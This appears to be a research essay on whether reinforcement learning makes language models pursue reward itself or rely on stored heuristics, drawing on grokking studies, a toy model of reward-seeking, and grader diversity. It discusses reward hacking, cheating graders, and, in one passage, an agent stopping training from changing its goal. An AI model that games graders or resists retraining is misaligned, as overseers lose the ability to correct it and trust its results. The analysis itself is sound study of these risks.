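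Large models probably have too much memory for one general goal to beat many stored heuristics. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured how much random information small transformers can memorize and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. If the same rate held for a model with a trillion parameters, 1% of them could store about 157 million heuristics of 50 bits each, or 785,000 of 10,000 bits each. This extrapolates a long way from tiny networks, but even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be room for a large collection of heuristics.

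A critic of the essay also doubted that training could ever be varied enough. The required variety might take a trillion episodes, and by then a capable agent would have settled on some imperfect goal and perhaps found a way to stop training from changing it. The critic added that a collection of heuristics can include one for unfamiliar situations, which uses general planning for a while, stores the result and then returns control to the others. Such a collection could handle new tasks without having reward as its goal. The essay's author still expected training to push the planning toward reward, because plans that lead to anything else score badly.

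### A measured crossover in small networks

Training can favor a general solution long before the network runs out of room to memorize. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measured the point where this happens in a one-layer transformer. The network had to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible pairs. A network can memorize the answers to its training pairs or learn a general method that treats the numbers as rotations and works for every pair.

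Their explanation depends on weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit must store another answer for each new training pair, so it needs larger weights to stay equally confident. The general method doesn't have to change. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient for small datasets and the general method for large ones, with a critical size in between. To check this, they trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general method did not.

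They also predicted that a network could lose the general method. When they further trained networks that had learned it on a small enough subset of the same pairs, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero, though the networks still answered every training pair correctly. Near the critical size, some networks learned a mixture of the two solutions, and one of these got 83% of unseen pairs right. If reward-seeking follows the same pattern, a model could acquire it during varied training and lose it in a later stage with only a few types of task.

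The critical size varies, though, and a network seems to need less varied training to keep a general solution than to develop one. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs sometimes reached 70% accuracy on unseen pairs, while networks that already had the general method kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs.

Song and Ye later trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, which undoes multiplication in the same kind of remainder arithmetic. They compared how long the models took to learn the general method with how long they took to memorize an equal number of random answers. Larger models memorized faster. Small models often learned the general method straight away, even when they had room to memorize the data. With training sets of about 19,300 and 19,700 pairs, no model size memorized first in all ten runs. So variety can favor a general solution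 by making it relatively quick to learn as well as more efficient.

These experiments don't test how extra computation affects which solution wins. Both solutions to the addition task run in a single forward pass of the same network, so the general method takes no longer than looking up an answer. An experiment on reward-seeking would need a general solution that uses more steps or tokens than the stored ones. The point at which the general solution wins would then also depend on how strongly training penalizes the extra steps or tokens.

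Weight decay was also far stronger than it may be in reinforcement learning. In Varma and colleagues' standard setup, it shrank each weight by a thousandth per step, a thousand times the rate in the earlier example of unused overrides. Their theory predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of the decay, and their results agree. But weaker decay makes the transition slower, so a training run could end before it happens. Networks sometimes switch to the general method without any weight decay, which their explanation doesn't cover.

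Finally, the explanation leaves out the many drives between memorized ones, such as "add a line for the missing special case", and the fully general "get reward". One of these is "make the tests pass", which applies to a great many tasks but not to every grader. Training that favors general solutions could produce this drive instead of "get reward".

### How the toy model of reward-seeking works

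*Physics of RL* models the competition between reward-seeking and heuristics directly. It sorts a policy's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. For each training environment:

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking reasoning, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest, which the post calls the local skill. Reward-seeking has an advantage when S is larger than L. If training adjusts the log-odds of p to increase the expected reward, the push toward reward-seeking is:

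p × (1 − p) × (S − L)

Suppose S is 0.60 and L is 0.50. When half of all attempts involve reward-seeking, the push is 0.025. When only one attempt in a thousand does, the push is about 0.0001, or 250 times weaker. In the model, each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, and either could eventually earn the full reward. At one in a thousand, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

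In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a lead that the local skill is slow to close, or if it starts level and improves much faster. A comment on the post suggests it might improve faster because thinking explicitly about reward could lead a model to try better strategies and to apply what it learns elsewhere. But the comment also says that narrower drives might instead make the best strategies easier to notice.

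Variety enters the model through transfer. When a policy learns to reason about the grader in one environment, it also does so somewhat more often in similar ones, and skills can transfer in the same way. If each environment passes on a fraction t of its learning to every other, and there are N of them, then:

effective learning speed = speed in one environment × (1 + (N − 1) × t)

With 101 environments and a t of 0.1, learning is 11 times as fast as in a single environment. If reward-seeking transfers at this rate and local skills don't transfer, only reward-seeking is learned faster.

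The post defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. In its main example, reward-seeking transfers well while local skills hardly transfer. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate. This relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting share multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor.

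The post also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in similarity, starting skill and learning speed. The pattern was the same, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. This gives a reason to expect that more variety favors reward-seeking. But the simulations rescale the distances between environments to make different setups comparable, so the critical diversity they produce doesn't predict how many environments real training would need before reward-seeking is favored.

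### Adding a running cost to the model

In a footnote, *Physics of RL* sets aside speed penalties, such as penalties for long reasoning. One commenter thought the model should account for resource use and gave two opposing intuitions. The first is that skills take resources to learn, so if reward-seeking generalizes very well and local skills don't, training should favor reward-seeking, however rare it is at the start, because it gives the same performance with fewer resources. The second is that if reward-seeking only works by drawing on the local skill in each environment, it isn't worth having, because improving the local skill would help the policy more.

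The first intuition concerns the resources needed to learn and store skills, and the transfer terms already capture part of it. The post has no term for running cost, but one is easy to add. If reasoning about the grader lowers the reward by c in each attempt that uses it, then:

net gap = S − L − c

The table uses two values of c from earlier examples: 0.03 for writing 300 tokens about the grader every time, and 0.002 for a reward-seeker that stores most of its conclusions. S is 0.60 throughout.

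| Local skill (L) | Gap without a running cost | Net gap at c = 0.03 | Net gap at c = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.098 |
| 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.002 |

Running cost matters most when heuristics already score nearly as well as reward-seeking. When heuristics are much worse, a cost of 0.03 removes less than a third of reward-seeking's advantage, but once the local skill passes 0.57, the same cost makes training favor heuristics instead. Storing conclusions makes this reversal come much later, and a net gap as small as −0.002 could easily be too small for training to correct.

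The running cost also changes how training ends. In the original model, the push toward reward-seeking disappears once the local skill catches up, and reward-seeking keeps whatever share of attempts it has gained. With a running cost, training then starts to reduce that share. But if reward-seeking already accounts for 95% of attempts, the local skill gets only 5% of the practice and may never come close enough for the cost to matter.

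That protection depends on the model's assumption that the two skills are completely separate, but in real coding tasks they overlap heavily. A policy that thinks about hidden tests while debugging still gets practice at debugging, which also helps when it isn't thinking about the tests. If most of that practice carries over, the local skill catches up even in a policy that nearly always seeks reward, and the running cost then puts reward-seeking at a disadvantage.

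With many environments, the balance depends on how many have weak heuristics. Suppose that a policy either reasons about the grader everywhere or nowhere, and that the local skill is 0.50 in new environments and 0.59 in familiar ones. At c = 0.03, if x is the share of new environments, the average net gap is:

0.07 × x − 0.02 × (1 − x)

This is positive when x is above about 22%. A steady supply of new environments can keep the share above that level, but it falls if developers train on the same set for a long time. A policy that recognizes new environments and reasons about the grader only in those can do well with a much smaller share.

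### Many tasks can share a few graders

Mallen and Shlegeris expect new environments to strengthen general motives, but they allow that developers may use only a handful of reward functions. These claims are compatible because a new environment can use an existing kind of grader.

Even with ten thousand software repositories as training environments, one drive to make tests pass works in all of them if hidden tests grade each one. In the terms of the toy model, this drive is a local skill that transfers just as well as reward-seeking does. The main result in *Physics of RL* assumes that local skills hardly transfer, so it wouldn't apply here. Wide transfer doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from other useful habits. A commenter on the post made a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

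When comparing goals, N in the storage formula should count kinds of grader, not kinds of task. Suppose a developer uses unit tests, an exact-match check for mathematics, a style model and a judge for conversations. If each drive takes 50 bits, a kludge needs 200 bits to cover these four graders, and a reward-seeker saves 150 bits by replacing the four drives with one pointer. That saving is probably too small to make up for any noticeable extra computation at run time. The practical skills for each task take far more room, but both policies need them.

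The argument is weaker when graders of the same kind reward different things. If a developer gives the judging model separate criteria for every task, a drive like "be polite and concise" won't always work. "Satisfy the judge's criteria" would work, but a policy with this drive has to work out the criteria whenever the prompt leaves them out. On those tasks, it would do almost the same computation as a reward-seeker and behave like one. As graders become more varied, the narrow drives that still cover them become harder to distinguish from reward-seeking and lose their computational advantage over it.

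Flaws in graders also create differences. If one task in twenty has tests that go beyond the request, and these flaws follow a pattern, a heuristic such as "cover neighboring cases too" might recover most of the lost reward. Reward-seeking gains the most from flaws that are common but irregular, as long as the policy can detect them from the prompt.

*Physics of RL* proposes a way to test this with language models. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tune a model to sometimes reason this way. They would then train copies of the model on single environments and on sets of different sizes. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should need a smaller starting share to take over when the set is larger. The experiment would be more informative if it also varied the number of graders and the number of tasks separately, and penalized token use in some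 runs.

### When heuristics come first

Policies don't learn everything at once, and an early heuristic can remove the signal that would have favored a more general goal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how this works in Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. If k out of n attempts are correct and the reward is simply right or wrong, the size of the update is proportional to:

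√(k × (n − k)) / n

With eight attempts, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when seven are correct and zero when all eight are. A policy that solves a task 95% of the time gets all eight right in about two groups out of three, and learns nothing from those groups. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

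If a policy learns stored heuristics that reliably solve a type of task before it has often reasoned about graders, training puts little pressure on it to replace them on those tasks, even if the general goal would be simpler. A length penalty further disadvantages reward-seekers, because it has its greatest effect on the same tasks.

Training on more tasks that a heuristic fails can instead make a network less likely to learn the general rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. A network could take a shortcut by checking only whether the largest number was odd or even. Among two-layer networks of one design, 23 of 30 learned the true rule when the shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples, but none of 30 did when it worked for only half.

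Chou and Hoang think a reliable shortcut helps because the network learns it quickly and then has almost no error left on the examples where it works. Most of the remaining training signal then comes from the exceptions, which seems to push the larger networks toward the true rule. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. The effect also depended on network size. When the shortcut worked on 90% of examples, none of the 30 smallest networks, which had one layer, learned the true rule. By analogy, a large policy that has learned the narrow fix might learn about graders mainly from the few tasks where that fix fails.

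But these networks saw the correct answer to every example, whereas reinforcement learning only scores what the policy tries. If a policy solves an exceptional task 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about 92% of the time, and right-or-wrong rewards then produce no update. The policy can learn such exceptions only if it sometimes departs from its usual behavior. Reasoning about the grader may lead it to try the broad fix, and training then reinforces that reasoning when the fix works. If the policy almost never reasons this way, it may take a long time to learn the exceptions.

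Goals that a policy acquires early can also persist when later training rewards something else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to find an object of a particular shape and color in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. After the second round of training, the agents still valued features of the first object. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly, and they valued the second object's new feature less than they would have otherwise.

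Similarly, a coding agent that learns early to value passing tests, and later gets most of its reward from passing them, may come to value passing tests more while hardly learning to value the style score or reward in general. The comparison is loose because the maze agents were small networks that saw only pixels and had none of the knowledge a language model brings to training. A language model may already have a concept of reward, and even a habit of reasoning about graders, before reinforcement learning begins.

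### Starting shares and the length of training

If these patterns already exist, reinforcement learning may mostly change which ones the model uses. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a simple case by training a one-billion-parameter language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. Before reinforcement learning, the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A, and the model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions themselves were the same.

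If training works like this, the model already contains the goal, so the goal's description length matters mainly by affecting how common the goal is at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues also analyzed an idealized version in which training only changes how often a model uses each of several fixed policies. They proved that policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. When policies tie for the highest reward, whichever was more common at the start keeps increasing its lead. Here, a reward-seeker that would otherwise tie with a kludge would eventually disappear if its running cost lowered its reward at all. A reward-seeker that still scored higher despite its running cost would eventually win, however rare it was at first.

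Real training stops long before the policy reaches the behaviour it would eventually settle on. A post from the research group Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, gives an example in which honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. When cheating starts out rare, the simulated policy first learns to work honestly, and turns to cheating only if training continues for long enough. The example has only one task, so it doesn't show how more varied training would change when the policy switches.

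Running cost can delay reward-seeking in the same way. In the *Physics of RL* model with fixed skills, the time it takes for reward-seeking to grow from a small starting share to half of all attempts is roughly:

time ∝ 1 / (starting share × net gap)

A running cost of 0.03 reduces a gap of 0.10 to 0.07 and makes this time about 43% longer. If the gap is only 0.04, the same cost makes it four times as long. The local skill keeps improving during the extra time, so it may close the gap completely. More varied training can shorten this time, but only if the policy's reasoning about graders transfers between environments better than its heuristics do.
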